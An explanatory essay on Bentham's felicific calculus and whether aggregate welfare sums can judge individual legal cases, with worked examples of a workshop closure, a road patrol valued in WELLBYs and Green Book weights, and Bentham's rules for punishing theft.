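# Bentham's welfare calculus and the judging of individual legal cases

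## How Bentham's calculus works, and what it means to judge a person individually

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) was an English legal theorist and reformer. He held that a law is good or bad according to the pleasure and pain it causes the people it affects, and he described a procedure for judging this: value each pleasure and pain, add them up for one person, do the same for everyone else, and see whether the total shows more pleasure or more pain. Later writers named this procedure the felicific calculus. Bentham addressed it mainly to legislators, who make rules for whole populations. A court decides what will happen to one named person, and many people think that this person can demand a decision on his or her own case, which a total over the whole community may not provide.

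### Bentham and the principle of utility

Bentham was the son of a London attorney. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) recounts that he entered Oxford at twelve, later heard William Blackstone lecture there on English law and found glaring fallacies in the reasoning, became a barrister in 1769, and gave up practice after a single brief. In 1769 he also came upon the idea of utility in the writings of David Hume, Claude-Adrien Helvétius and Cesare Beccaria, and he turned to redesigning the law. He planned a complete code of law founded on utility, which he called a pannomion. His best-known book, printed in 1780 and published with additions in 1789, laid the groundwork for the penal part of the code.

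In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham defines the principle of utility as one that approves or disapproves of every action according to its apparent tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of "the party whose interest is in question". That party may be an individual or a whole community, and "every action" includes every measure of government. In *Bentham's Chapter I*, Sverdlik (2023) therefore classes Bentham as an "act" utilitarian, who applies the standard to particular acts, rather than a "rule" utilitarian, who applies it to general rules and judges acts by those rules.

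Bentham calls the community a "fictitious body" whose interest is only "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". Anyone who appeals to the public good must therefore be able to point to particular people who will feel better or worse. Because the standard adds interests together, gains to some members can outweigh a loss to another. In a note to the 1823 edition, Bentham added that the number of interests affected contributes more than anything else to the standard of right and wrong.

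Bentham writes that an act conforms to utility when its tendency to increase the happiness of the community is greater than its tendency to diminish it. Taken literally, this test approves any act that brings more pleasure than pain, even if not doing it would have been better. In *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2018) gives the example of an act that brings 2 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, which passes the literal test although not doing it would have brought 3 units of pleasure and no pain. The literal test also fails when both options hurt, say by 1 unit and by 2, because it condemns both. Gustafsson argues, partly from what Bentham wrote about the logic of commands and prohibitions, that Bentham meant to compare each act with not doing it. Sverdlik also finds that the 1780 text seems not to require the greatest possible happiness, but concludes that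 Bentham, on balance, thought it did. A court can use only the comparative reading, since almost anything a judge orders or declines to order hurts somebody.

### The seven dimensions and the six steps

Chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* begins with a single pleasure or pain felt by one person. Its value depends on four circumstances: its intensity, duration, certainty or uncertainty, and "propinquity or remoteness", meaning how soon it will come.

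Two more circumstances apply when judging the act that causes the pleasure or pain. Fecundity is the chance that more of the same kind will follow, pleasures after a pleasure or pains after a pain. Purity is the chance that the opposite kind will not follow. Bentham says that these two are strictly properties of the act, so they do not count toward the value of the sensation itself. The seventh circumstance, extent, is the number of people affected.

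Bentham thought that people already reason this way about property. The price of an estate in land is higher the longer the buyer will hold it, the more certain he is to get it, and the sooner he will get it. Buyers and sellers leave out intensity, he added, because it depends on how each person will use the land. So one of the four basic circumstances cannot be estimated without knowing something about the individual, as Bentham said in the chapter that sets out the calculus.

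The procedure starts with any one of the people whom the act seems to affect most immediately.

1. Value each pleasure that the act seems to produce in that person at first.
2. Value each pain that it seems to produce at first.
3. Value each pleasure that comes later.
4. Value each pain that comes later.
5. Add up the pleasures, add up the pains, and take the balance. This gives the good or bad tendency of the act for that person.
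6. Repeat the process for everyone whose interests the act seems to concern. Add together the good balances, add together the bad ones, and take the balance of the two.

Each person gets a separate account before anything is added across people. After step 5, though, each person is represented by a single number, and after step 6 only the total remains.

### A workshop and twenty neighbours

Suppose a court can close a noisy workshop for 30 days. Every figure below compares closing it with leaving it open. The owner would certainly lose 8 units of happiness a day. Closing the workshop has a 50% chance of bringing its twenty neighbours quiet, and if it does, each of them would gain 1 unit a day.

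| | Units a day | Days | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | −8 | 30 | 1 | −240 |
| One neighbour | +1 | 30 | ½ | +15 |
| Twenty neighbours together | | | | +300 |
| Balance | | | | +60 |

The balance favours closing the workshop by 60. The owner stands to lose sixteen times what any one neighbour can expect to gain, so the calculus supports closing only because of extent, the number of people affected. With sixteen neighbours the two sides would tie, and with fifteen the workshop would stay open. The result is about as sensitive to certainty. If the chance of quiet were 40 per cent, twenty neighbours would produce a tie. Nobody in the street has both the loss and the gains, and this is the basis of the objection that philosophers call the separateness of persons.

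Chapter IV contains no formula. Bentham lists what makes a value greater or less and does not say how to combine the items, so the multiplication in the table is a modern reading. It has some support in a later work, the *Codification Proposal* of 1822, in which Bentham advertised his services as a writer of legal codes to the nations of the world. Gustafsson takes the discussion there to suggest this rule:

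*value = intensity × duration × probability × e^(−rt)*

Here *t* is the number of years until the pleasure or pain occurs, and *r* is the yearly rate at which later pleasures and pains are discounted. Bentham used 5 per cent as an illustration, but Gustafsson notes that Bentham never said which rate was right. Over 30 days, this rate hardly matters. But if the owner lost his 240 units now and the neighbours' relief came five years later, discounting at 5 per cent a year would reduce their 300 units to about 234. That is less than the owner's loss, so the court should leave the workshop alone.

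The weak figures in the table are the intensities, 8 and 1. Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, points out that in the same proposal Bentham called intensity "not susceptible of precise expression" and claimed that the other circumstances were. Warke gives the example of two friends, Ben and Geri, who are choosing between two photography exhibitions. The larger one has more to see but includes images that some religious people find impious. Impiety pains Ben but does not bother Geri. With made-up but precise weights for each friend, the larger exhibition is worth 6.8 units to Ben and 7.2 to Geri, and the smaller one is worth 9 to Ben and 6 to Geri. Under Bentham's rule, "everybody to tell for one, nobody for more than one", the friends should go to the smaller exhibition, by 15 units to 14, although Geri would prefer the larger. Two people like Geri should go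 to the larger one.

So the calculus depends on who the people are, because it uses their particular responses at every step. A further difficulty is whether anyone can measure those responses or compare two people's on one scale.

The table also covers only first effects. Fecundity and purity concern later effects, which are counted at steps 3 and 4. Suppose customers drift away during the closure and the owner keeps losing 3 units a day for 30 days after he reopens. His first pain is then fecund, because it produces 90 further units of pain, and the balance moves from 60 in favour of closing to 30 against. If he spends the idle month fitting better machinery and profits from it afterwards, his first pain is impure, because a pleasure follows it. The neighbours' relief is fecund if better sleep improves their health, and impure if the closure starts a feud.

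In practice, each later pleasure or pain gets its own row in the table, with its own intensity, duration and probability. Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a set of notes for an ethics course, gives a trial formula that adds a second product for future effects to the product for the first ones. It asks students to work out where purity and extent should go. On Bentham's definitions, neither fecundity nor purity needs a multiplier, because counting all the later pleasures and pains already includes both.

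The 90 units show how much the result can depend on how far ahead the court counts. A court would close the workshop if it looked 30 days ahead but not if it looked 60 days ahead. Bentham sets no time limit. He asks for each pleasure and pain that "appears to be produced", which leaves the limit to the foresight of whoever does the calculation.

### Not to be strictly pursued

No judge could fill in such a table before every order, and Bentham writes directly after the six steps that it is "not to be expected that this process should be strictly pursued" before every moral judgment or every legislative or judicial operation. He adds that it may, however, "be always kept in view", and that the closer the actual process comes to it, the more exact the actual process will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the calculus as a model of the ideal calculation. On its account, Bentham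 thought that in most situations it was enough to go by the general tendencies of actions, as shown by past experience.

The proviso answers the complaint that the sum is impractical by relaxing the method without changing the standard. A judge who closes the workshop because closures usually do more good than harm has roughly estimated the same sum, and Bentham would assess the estimate by how close it came to the exact one. The proviso does not answer an owner who objects that the judge estimated the wrong thing.

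It may even make his position worse, because a judge learns the general tendency of closing workshops from other workshops. Bentham recognised that generalising leaves out individual differences. Quinn's *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) quotes a manuscript on civil law in which Bentham says that his propositions about wealth must set aside each individual's peculiarities, since these are inscrutable and may differ from person to person, and no general proposition would otherwise be possible. That is reasonable for a legislator, but a judge has the individual present and can ask about those peculiarities.

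### Equity

More than two thousand years earlier, Aristotle had described the same difficulty in law. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he starts with a puzzle. People praise both what is just and what is equitable, but they treat the equitable as if it were different and better. If the two really differ, it seems that one of them cannot be good.

His solution is that equity is a kind of justice, and is better than legal justice because it corrects it. The correction is necessary because every law is general, and on some matters no general statement is right in every case. On those matters the lawmaker goes by what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle places the fault in the subject matter, human action, which does not fall into uniform kinds, and not in the law or the lawmaker. When the general words are wrong for a case, the right course is to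 supply what "the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle compares such a decision to the lead rule that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. A passage on equity from his *Rhetoric*, in *The Complete Aristotle*, gives a more legal example. A law on wounding cannot list the kinds and sizes of weapons, because a lifetime would be too short to complete the list.

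Suppose a by-law closes any workshop for 30 days if it makes noise after ten at night. One night a workshop owner runs a loud pump to keep flood water out of his neighbours' cellars. The by-law's wording covers him, but its author would have made an exception for floods if asked. On Aristotle's account, a court that makes that exception acts justly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "natural equity" among the phrases that Bentham dismissed as empty, along with "moral sense" and "natural justice", because he thought they express only the sentiment of the person who uses them. This criticism does not fit Aristotle's version of equity very well. Aristotle tells the judge to consider the lawmaker's purpose and the facts the lawmaker did not foresee, and two judges can argue about both. A follower of Bentham could also accept the exception for the flood, because a lawmaker who aimed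 at happiness would have wanted it and Bentham's calculation for that night supports it too. The two approaches should agree wherever a rule was meant to promote happiness and applying it in an unusual case would do no good. They are less likely to agree where making an exception for one person would harm others more than it helps him.

### Four demands

Aristotle's chapter is about the fit between a rule and a case. Lawyers and philosophers now tend to understand individualised judgement as requiring more, and the later cases test four separate requirements. The court should judge the person on his or her own conduct, rely on evidence about that person, consider the person's circumstances, and hear the person before judging. A court can meet some of these requirements and fail the rest, as the workshop shows.

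The table does not record whether the owner did anything wrong. The figures could be the same whether he had run an unlicensed forge at midnight or had kept to every condition of his permit and the neighbours had all moved in last year. Conduct counts in the sum only through its effects. For instance, closing law-abiding workshops may frighten other owners, and a careful calculator will add their fear to the pains. An owner who asks to be judged on his own conduct wants a different sort of reason. He thinks he should lose a month's living only because of something he did, however much the neighbours would gain in total.

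The demand about evidence concerns where the probability of one half comes from. An inspector might have measured the sound in the street and been unable to tell whether it came from this workshop or the one next door. Or the court might have a register of past closures in the city, half of which brought quiet. The table shows 300 in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to the owner. He can answer the inspector by switching off his machines and letting everyone listen. Nothing he does would make the register less accurate, because none of its entries is about him.

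The calculus handles individual circumstances much better. Bentham's procedure counts each pain at its value to the person who suffers it, so the 8 units ought to be this owner's loss, not the average for owners. If he has savings, his loss may be 4, and the balance in favour of closing rises to 180. If a month without income would make him lose his home, his loss may be 15, and the balance becomes 150 against closing. Bentham applied the same idea to punishment and wanted the law to allow for differences between offenders. Critics of the calculus often overlook this strength.

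Bentham's calculus considers circumstances because they change how much a loss hurts, but people also plead circumstances that bear on blame. An owner who worked at night because he had spent his days nursing a sick child may suffer no more from a closure than any other owner, but most judges would still want to know about the child.

A defender of the calculus can rightly say that hearings produce better figures, and we can calculate the benefit. Suppose the only doubt is whether the noise comes from this workshop, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If it does, closing the workshop brings quiet to all twenty neighbours and is worth 600 − 240 = 360. If it doesn't, the owner loses 240 and nobody benefits. A court that closes the workshop without a hearing can expect the average of the two results, which is the 60 in the table. A court that first hears the owner and learns the truth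 closes the workshop only if it is the source of the noise, so it can expect half of 360, or 180. The hearing is therefore worth 120 units.

Under Bentham's standard, then, the owner gets a hearing as long as the delay and expense come to less than 120. If they come to 150, the court should close his workshop without hearing him, despite a 50% chance that it will be shut for the month because of noise somebody else makes. Someone who believes the owner has a right to speak before the court decides will want the hearing in both cases.

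## Bentham's road patrol and the measurement of public welfare

A legislator cannot question everyone a law will affect, and seldom needs to. Bentham's calculus is most likely to work for a policy that covers a whole population. In 1798 Bentham outlined such a policy, a "National Watch" that would patrol the roads outside towns and cities, mainly to reduce highway robbery.

### The patrol and its missing figures

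The outline grew out of Bentham's work for Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate and police reformer. Quinn (2021), in *Bentham on Preventive Police*, recounts that Bentham drafted two bills for Colquhoun in 1798 and 1799, one to regulate the police on the Thames and one to create a central Board of Police. Parliament passed only a cut-down version of the first, the Thames Police Act of 1800. The National Watch was part of the second bill and was never created.

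Sverdlik, in *Bentham’s Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780* (2025), reads the sketch as a cost-benefit analysis. The main benefit is preventing robberies, and the main cost is the expense of running the patrol. Bentham assumed that money would measure both. He could not fill in the amounts because he did not know, or claim to know, how many robberies a patrol would prevent, how much taxpayers would pay to avoid them, or what the patrol would cost.

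An invented example shows how the three unknowns combine. Suppose robbers hold up 50 people a year on a road. A patrol would cost £250 a year and prevent half the robberies, and avoiding one robbery is worth £20. The benefit is 25 × £20 = £500, which exceeds the cost by £250. If the patrol prevented only 12 robberies, the benefit would be £240, which is £10 less than the cost.

The £20 has to cover the alarm a robbery causes as well as the contents of the purse. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham uses a robbery on the road to explain how the harm of a crime spreads to other people who hear of it and may have to travel the same way. Taxpayers who paid for a patrol would be paying partly to be rid of that fear, though most of them will never meet a robber. Bentham also counted a criminal's pleasure in his crime as a benefit and the pain of his punishment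 as a cost, though Sverdlik notes that some economists now reject including them. If a robber would have got £5 worth of pleasure from each purse, preventing 25 robberies deprives the robbers of £125 worth of pleasure, and the patrol's net benefit falls by half.

England had no national crime statistics in 1798. Twenty years earlier, Bentham had proposed collecting figures on prisoners, and the Board of Police bill would have required the government to publish national data on crime. The first national returns, which went back to 1805, appeared in 1810 after a bill by the reformer Samuel Romilly required them. Romilly hoped they would settle more than they did. Prosecutions had risen after Parliament stopped hanging pickpockets, and he took this to mean that victims had previously refused to send a thief to the gallows. According to Sverdlik, later inquiries did not support this. Prosecution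 counts alone cannot distinguish a change in crime from a change in victims' willingness to go to court, and counting robberies before and after a patrol would raise a similar problem.

*Utilitarianism and Policing in the United States* (Nagin, 2021) credits Bentham with pioneering what is now called policy analysis. That seems a fair description of the method, but economists did not produce rigorous studies of penal policy with all the money values filled in until the 1980s.

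### Money as a stand-in for pleasure

Bentham had thought about the money values long before the patrol. In "Value", a manuscript of the late 1770s, he tried to get around the problem of measuring intensity by looking at what people pay to have pleasant experiences or avoid painful ones. These payments give the legislator an indirect measure of the feelings.

Quinn's *Bentham on Mensuration* cites a note in which Bentham explains that money is attractive as a measure of pleasure because, unlike pleasure, it divides into parts that one can count. He called money the "direct and proper measure" of pleasure that money itself causes. He still thought it an exact measure of pleasure from other causes, and the only one available. Elsewhere he made exceptions, conceding that the pain of damaged honour might have no price.

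British officials still use the method. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which sets out how departments must appraise spending proposals, calls it revealed preference. An analyst can estimate what a park is worth by comparing the prices of houses near it and far from it, or by adding up the time and fares visitors spend to get there.

A pound does not buy the same amount of happiness for everyone, because each extra pound adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of income. Bentham likewise thought a richer man was likely to be happier than a poorer one, but not in proportion to his wealth. In his manuscripts he allowed that, for small sums, treating happiness as proportional to money was accurate enough for practical use. But that allowance compares small sums held by the same person, so it does not help when one sum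 belongs to a rich man and the other to a poor one.

The *Green Book* corrects for this with a welfare weight:

*weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3*

Incomes are first adjusted for household size and make-up. The exponent 1.3 is an estimate, from international evidence, of how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. A group with half the national median income has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5, and a group with twice the median has a weight of about 0.4. So £1 for the poorer group counts as much as £6 for the richer one. With an exponent of 1, it would count as much as £4.

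The weight can change where a patrol goes. Suppose the government can afford to patrol only one of two roads. A hundred merchants with incomes of £1,000 use the first, and each would pay 20 shillings a year for protection. A hundred carters with incomes of £50 use the second, and each would pay one shilling. Before weighting, the patrol is worth 2,000 shillings on the merchants' road and 100 on the carters'. But a merchant has twenty times a carter's income, and 20^1.3 is about 49, so one shilling from a carter represents as much welfare as 49 from a merchant. After weighting, the patrol is worth more on the carters' road, by about 4,900 to 2,000. The *Green Book* requires analysts who apply weights to show the unweighted result as well, so that ministers can see how much the weights change the result.

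### Comparing one person with another

The weighting assumes that a carter and a merchant with the same income would benefit equally from a shilling. Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, denied that science could establish this. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he accepted that a person values extra income less as his income grows. But he argued that this does not show that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor man increases total satisfaction, because no observation can compare the two men's satisfactions. Each man can report which of two things he prefers, but neither can observe how strong the other's preference is.

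If the noisy workshop closes, its owner loses 240 units and his neighbours gain 300. If we double every number that describes the owner's likes and dislikes, the new numbers predict exactly the same choices, since nothing he does depends on the size of the unit. The court therefore cannot tell from his behaviour which scale is right. But doubling raises his loss to 480, which changes a balance of 60 in favour of closing to 180 against.

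In 1938 Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who informed a British official, a follower of Bentham, that a Brahmin was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin and was willing to treat people as equally capable of happiness, but he thought this was a moral assumption that no demonstration could force the Brahmin to accept.

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to avoid comparing people's feelings. They proposed to call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in money and still be better off, whether or not they actually paid. Much cost-benefit analysis relies on this test. But the test counts a pound the same whoever gains or loses it, so the patrol would again go to the merchants' road.

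John Harsanyi, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on game theory, defended the comparison itself. In a paper of 1953 he imagined someone choosing between policies with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people affected, with that person's tastes as well as his income. If there are *n* people, a rational chooser in this position would pick the policy with the highest value of

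*(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n*

where each *u* is how good the policy is for one person. For a fixed population, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total, so self-interest under ignorance leads to Bentham's sum. In 1955 Harsanyi reached a similar result without the imaginary chooser. If every individual and the society as a whole choose rationally under risk, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then the society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

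The 1955 theorem leaves the weights open, so Robbins's question still needs an answer. Harsanyi answered that people compare satisfactions all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's place, and that they can correct for differences in upbringing, health and taste. He thought that if two people match in everything observable, nobody has grounds for supposing a hidden difference in how much they feel. Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a separate objection, that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, so they partly reflect attitudes to risk and may not measure how well a person's life is going.

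Harsanyi's reply seems good enough for government, though it does not refute Robbins. The rule against hidden differences is a sensible way to reason, but no experiment could confirm it. Sen also pointed out in 1970 that many conclusions need only rough comparisons. We don't need to know the exact rate of exchange between Nero's welfare and that of other Romans to say that he gained less from the burning of Rome than they lost. The decision to close the workshop is more sensitive to the rate, because it reverses if one of the owner's units is worth more than one and a quarter of his neighbours'.

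### Adding up moments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the decision theorists Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin criticized the use of money as a proxy on different grounds. Their paper *Back to Bentham?* (1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain the person feels. Economists had mostly measured decision utility rather than the experienced utility that Bentham cared about.

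Their method starts with reports made during an experience. The person rates how good or bad each moment is, with zero for neutral, and the ratings form a curve over time. The total utility of the episode is the area under the curve:

*total utility = ∫ u(t) dt*

This integral extends Bentham's intensity multiplied by duration to an intensity that varies. Raw ratings may not be evenly spaced, so a pain rated 8 need not be twice as bad as one rated 4. The paper therefore allows the ratings to be rescaled, using judgements about how long one pain must last to be as bad as another. It proves that an integral of this kind follows from three conditions: adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged, improving a moment never lowers the total, and replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better.

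People often don't choose the option with the least total pain. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. About two-thirds said they would rather repeat the longer trial. If the pain is 8 units per second for the first minute and 6 for the extra half-minute, the short trial contains 480 units of pain and the long trial 660. The volunteers seem to have judged each trial by its worst moment and its end, and to have paid little attention to its length.

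Their willingness to pay would presumably be wrong in the same way, and a legislator who relied on "Value" would rank the two trials in the wrong order. Moment-by-moment ratings avoid this error. They are also less unusual than they sound. Quinn points out that cognitive behavioural therapists regularly ask patients to score the intensity of their distress, and use the changes to track recovery. But a therapist compares a patient's 7 with the same patient's earlier 9. Adding two patients' ratings requires the assumption that a 7 means the same for both, and calculating the integral does not justify that assumption.

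### The price of a point

Nobody rates every moment for a whole country, so the British government uses a coarser measure. In surveys, people rate their satisfaction with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. One wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point for one person for one year. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) explains that adding WELLBYs assumes every person counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable, so a rise from 2 to 3 is worth the same as a rise from 8 to 9. The measure keeps Bentham's duration and extent but replaces his momentary pleasures with people's overall judgments of their lives, which may suffer from the same faults of memory as the cold-water choices.

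The UK Treasury set out the method in *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* in July 2021. The standard value of a WELLBY is £13,000 at 2019 prices, and HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the range as £10,000 to £16,000. The UK government's background paper reviewing methods and approaches explains that the lower figure keeps the WELLBY consistent with the value the Treasury already placed on a year of life in good health, while the upper figure comes from estimates of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. The conversion is linear, so a point is worth £13,000 whether it goes to a carter or a merchant. This removes the bias toward the rich when measuring benefits, but it assumes that both use the scale in the same way.

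The official figure has not changed since, apart from inflation. *Social impact made simpler* (2024), a guide by the consultancy State of Life, puts the value adjusted for inflation at £15,300. The Chancellor announced a review of the *Green Book* in January 2025, according to Webster's *The Green Book 2026* (2026). The new edition, published in February 2026, keeps the WELLBY but leaves its monetary value to the wellbeing guidance. When an MP asked in June 2026 about plans to update that guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 document and the February edition, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). Work on the method continues. A notice on Contracts Finder (2026), the government's procurement site, records a £75,300 contract, from January to March 2026, to find money values for further social and community benefits.

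Suppose a modern road patrol costs £2 million a year at 2019 prices and raises the life satisfaction of 20,000 residents by an average of 0.01 points for that year, a gain of 200 WELLBYs.

| Value of one WELLBY | Benefit | Benefit minus cost | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £2.0m | 0 | 1.0 |
| £13,000 | £2.6m | £0.6m | 1.3 |
| £16,000 | £3.2m | £1.2m | 1.6 |

The *Green Book* also calls for a switching value, the point at which the answer changes. At £13,000, the patrol breaks even if the average gain is about 0.0077 points, a very small difference for a survey to detect. Analysts must also reduce the estimated benefits, because officials tend to expect too much of their own plans. A cut of a quarter would reduce the benefits from £2.6 million to £1.95 million, which is less than the patrol would cost.

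Wellbeing analysts would estimate the 0.01 from statistical relationships between life satisfaction and people's circumstances, not by asking residents what the patrol had done for them. For example, analysts find that unemployed people are less satisfied than employed people even after allowing for lost income. Such an estimate is an average effect, based largely on data about people other than the residents.

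A total in WELLBYs also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The total is 200 if 20,000 people each gain 0.01 points, and also if 30,000 people each gain 0.01 while 100 others each lose one point. Under the *Green Book*, analysts should report significant effects on different groups and may not accept or reject a proposal on its benefit-cost ratio alone. Ministers have to weigh the distribution, the risks and any effects that have no price. This makes official practice more cautious than Bentham's sixth step, which keeps only the total.

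### Why an average will do here

For a general policy, though, one advantage of the average is that differences in how people use the 0 to 10 scale can largely cancel out. Suppose the true worth of a reported point varies between people with a standard deviation of 50 per cent. If these differences are independent of one another and unrelated to who benefits, the corresponding error in the average for 20,000 people is only about 0.35 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for one person, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The errors will not cancel if, say, the patrol serves villages where people are unusually reluctant to complain.

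The policy may also be a good bargain for each person it covers. On the 1798 road, the patrol costs £250 and prevents £500 of harm, which is sixpence and one shilling respectively for each of the 10,000 travellers. As long as they all run about the same risk, every traveller can expect to gain twice what he pays, and nobody has to accept a loss for someone else's benefit. The travellers are much like Harsanyi's imaginary chooser, who did not know who he would turn out to be, because none of them knows whom the robbers will stop. Some will pay their sixpence and still be robbed, but the policy does not determine which ones.

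Setting up a patrol by law also requires no finding about any particular person. No one is accused, so there is no conduct to examine and no evidence to rebut. If sixpence is too much for the poorest travellers, the legislator can exempt them as a class without hearing each of them.

Suppose, however, that the bill also closes an inn where the robbers are said to meet. The innkeeper pays his sixpence like everybody else and also loses his living. He can tell without any calculation that the bill leaves him worse off, and he will want to know what evidence there is that he had anything to do with the robberies.

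## Setting a punishment for theft by Bentham's rules

A criminal sentence singles out one person and hurts that person on purpose, which Bentham thought always needs a justification. In the chapter *Cases Unmeet for Punishment* of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he writes that "all punishment in itself is evil" and that, under the principle of utility, it is justified only as far as it promises to prevent some greater evil. He then describes the cases in which the law should not punish at all and gives thirteen rules for deciding how much to punish in the rest.

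### When not to punish

Bentham calls punishment groundless when the act does no harm on the whole. His main example is consent. Someone who takes a neighbour's ladder with the neighbour's free and fair consent has harmed nobody, because the neighbour is the best judge of what pleases or displeases him.

Punishment is inefficacious when it cannot prevent the act. If Parliament makes borrowing ladders a crime after someone has borrowed one, the new law could not have stopped the borrower. A law that the government never made known could not have stopped the borrower either. Bentham also put infancy and insanity under this heading.

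Punishment is unprofitable when it would cause more harm than it prevents. Bentham counts four kinds of harm: the frustration of law-abiding people who would have liked to do the forbidden act, the dread of offenders who expect punishment, the suffering of those who undergo it, and the distress of their families and friends. Finally, punishment is needless when something less harmful would work as well. If shopkeepers can stop most thefts of lace by keeping it behind the counter, the law has little reason to imprison people for stealing it.

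Bentham excuses an insane thief because the threat of punishment could not have influenced him, whereas most people would excuse him because he is not to blame. Bentham concludes that punishing him would cause pain for no benefit. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this does not follow, because punishing the insane might still deter sane people who hope to escape punishment by pretending to be mad. Bentham could answer that such punishments would alarm the public, but then the insane thief's excuse would depend on how other people react.

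Draper (2002) points out in *An Introduction to Jeremy Bentham's Theory of Punishment* that Bentham would see no reason to punish even a guilty person if we could know for certain that nobody would ever commit a similar offence again.

### What a thief should pay

For offences that the law should punish, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* gives the legislator four aims: to prevent every offence worth preventing, to steer people who will offend anyway toward less harmful offences, to give them reasons to do no more harm than their purpose requires, and to do all this with as little harm and expense as possible.

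Under Rule 1, the value of the punishment must at least outweigh the profit of the offence. Profit means any advantage that tempted the offender, not only money. If a thief gains 100 by stealing a roll of cloth and loses 80 through the penalty, he is still 20 ahead, and Bentham would regard his suffering as wasted.

Rule 2 allows more punishment for more harmful offences. Under Rule 3, the worse of two offences must carry enough extra punishment that a person who could commit either would prefer the lesser one. Under Rule 4, each further piece of harm should carry a further penalty. *The Rationale of Punishment*, which appeared under Bentham's name in 1830, has examples of Rules 3 and 4. If burglars face the same penalty for theft as for theft and murder, they have a reason to kill the witnesses. If a thief faces the same penalty for stealing ten shillings as for stealing five, he can take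 the second five without risking more punishment. Under Rule 5, the punishment should never exceed what the other rules require.

The examples may not be in Bentham's own words, because Richard Smith, a minor tax official, compiled the *Rationale* from Bentham's manuscripts and an earlier French version by Étienne Dumont (Bedau, *Bentham's Theory of Punishment*, 2004). But the rules themselves are also in the book that Bentham published.

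So far the thief is sure to pay, and most thieves hope not to. Rule 7 therefore requires the penalty to grow as it becomes less certain. The *Rationale* takes a crime that brings in £10 and carries one chance in two of punishment. A £10 penalty would then weigh on the offender's mind like a certain loss of £5, so the law must raise it to £20. In general:

*penalty > profit ÷ chance of punishment*

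If the courts punish one thief in four, the penalty for stealing the cloth must exceed 400. If they punish one in ten, it must exceed 1,000. These figures include whatever the court makes the thief give back, so returning the cloth accounts for the first 100. Rule 8 requires a similar increase for delay. If punishment comes two years after the theft and the thief discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the 400 rises to about 442.

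### Paying for the thieves who escape

Suppose a hundred people each gain 100 by stealing a roll of cloth, and the courts fine twenty-five of them 400 each. The fines total 10,000, the same as the gains from all hundred thefts, so each convicted thief has in effect paid for his own theft and three others. If the constables then grow lazy and catch only one thief in ten, the next person convicted of the same theft must pay 1,000. The extra 600 reflects the constables' laziness and the luck of other thieves, so a thief who asks for a sentence based on his own conduct has good reason to object.

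A defender of Rule 7 can say that the thief who is caught isn't being punished for the others' thefts. The law announced the penalty in advance, and every thief accepted the same one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 to gain 100, so the one who is caught can't complain that the others kept what they stole.

This is a good reply if all thieves face the same odds. But suppose half are clumsy and have a 40 per cent chance of punishment, while the other half are skilled and have a 10 per cent chance. The average is one in four, so the legislator sets the penalty just above 400. To a clumsy thief this is like a certain loss of 160, which is more than enough to deter him. To a skilled thief it is like a loss of 40, which won't deter him. A clumsy thief who overrates his skill, steals anyway and is punished suffers 150 more than was necessary to deter people like him. Penalties of 250 for the clumsy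 and 1,000 for the skilled would fit the individuals better, but a court would have to find out how good each thief was at stealing.

Rule 1 requires a heavier punishment the more a thief stands to gain, although people usually blame an offender less when the temptation was strong. Bentham agreed that giving in to a strong temptation shows less depravity, and he let this count in favour of a lighter sentence. The *Rationale* mentions a father who steals bread for his starving family. But Bentham would not let the punishment fall below the profit of the offence, since it would then hurt the offender without protecting anyone. The *Rationale* compares this to a surgeon who spares a patient a little pain by only half curing him.

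To a father with starving children, though, a loaf is worth more than almost anything a court could take from him, so Rule 1, applied strictly, would require a terrible penalty. Bentham's own exceptions suggest a better answer. Feeding the family would prevent the theft with less suffering, which would make the punishment needless.

### Offences that nobody has proved

Rule 9 applies when an offence shows that the offender has a habit. The penalty must then outweigh the total profit from the proven offence and the similar ones the offender has probably committed undetected. Bentham was thinking of counterfeiters, and the *Rationale* adds traders who use false weights. These people act for money, they seldom get caught, and few of them do it only once. Bentham called the method a "random mode of calculation" and admitted that it was severe, but he thought that without it such frauds would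 always be profitable.

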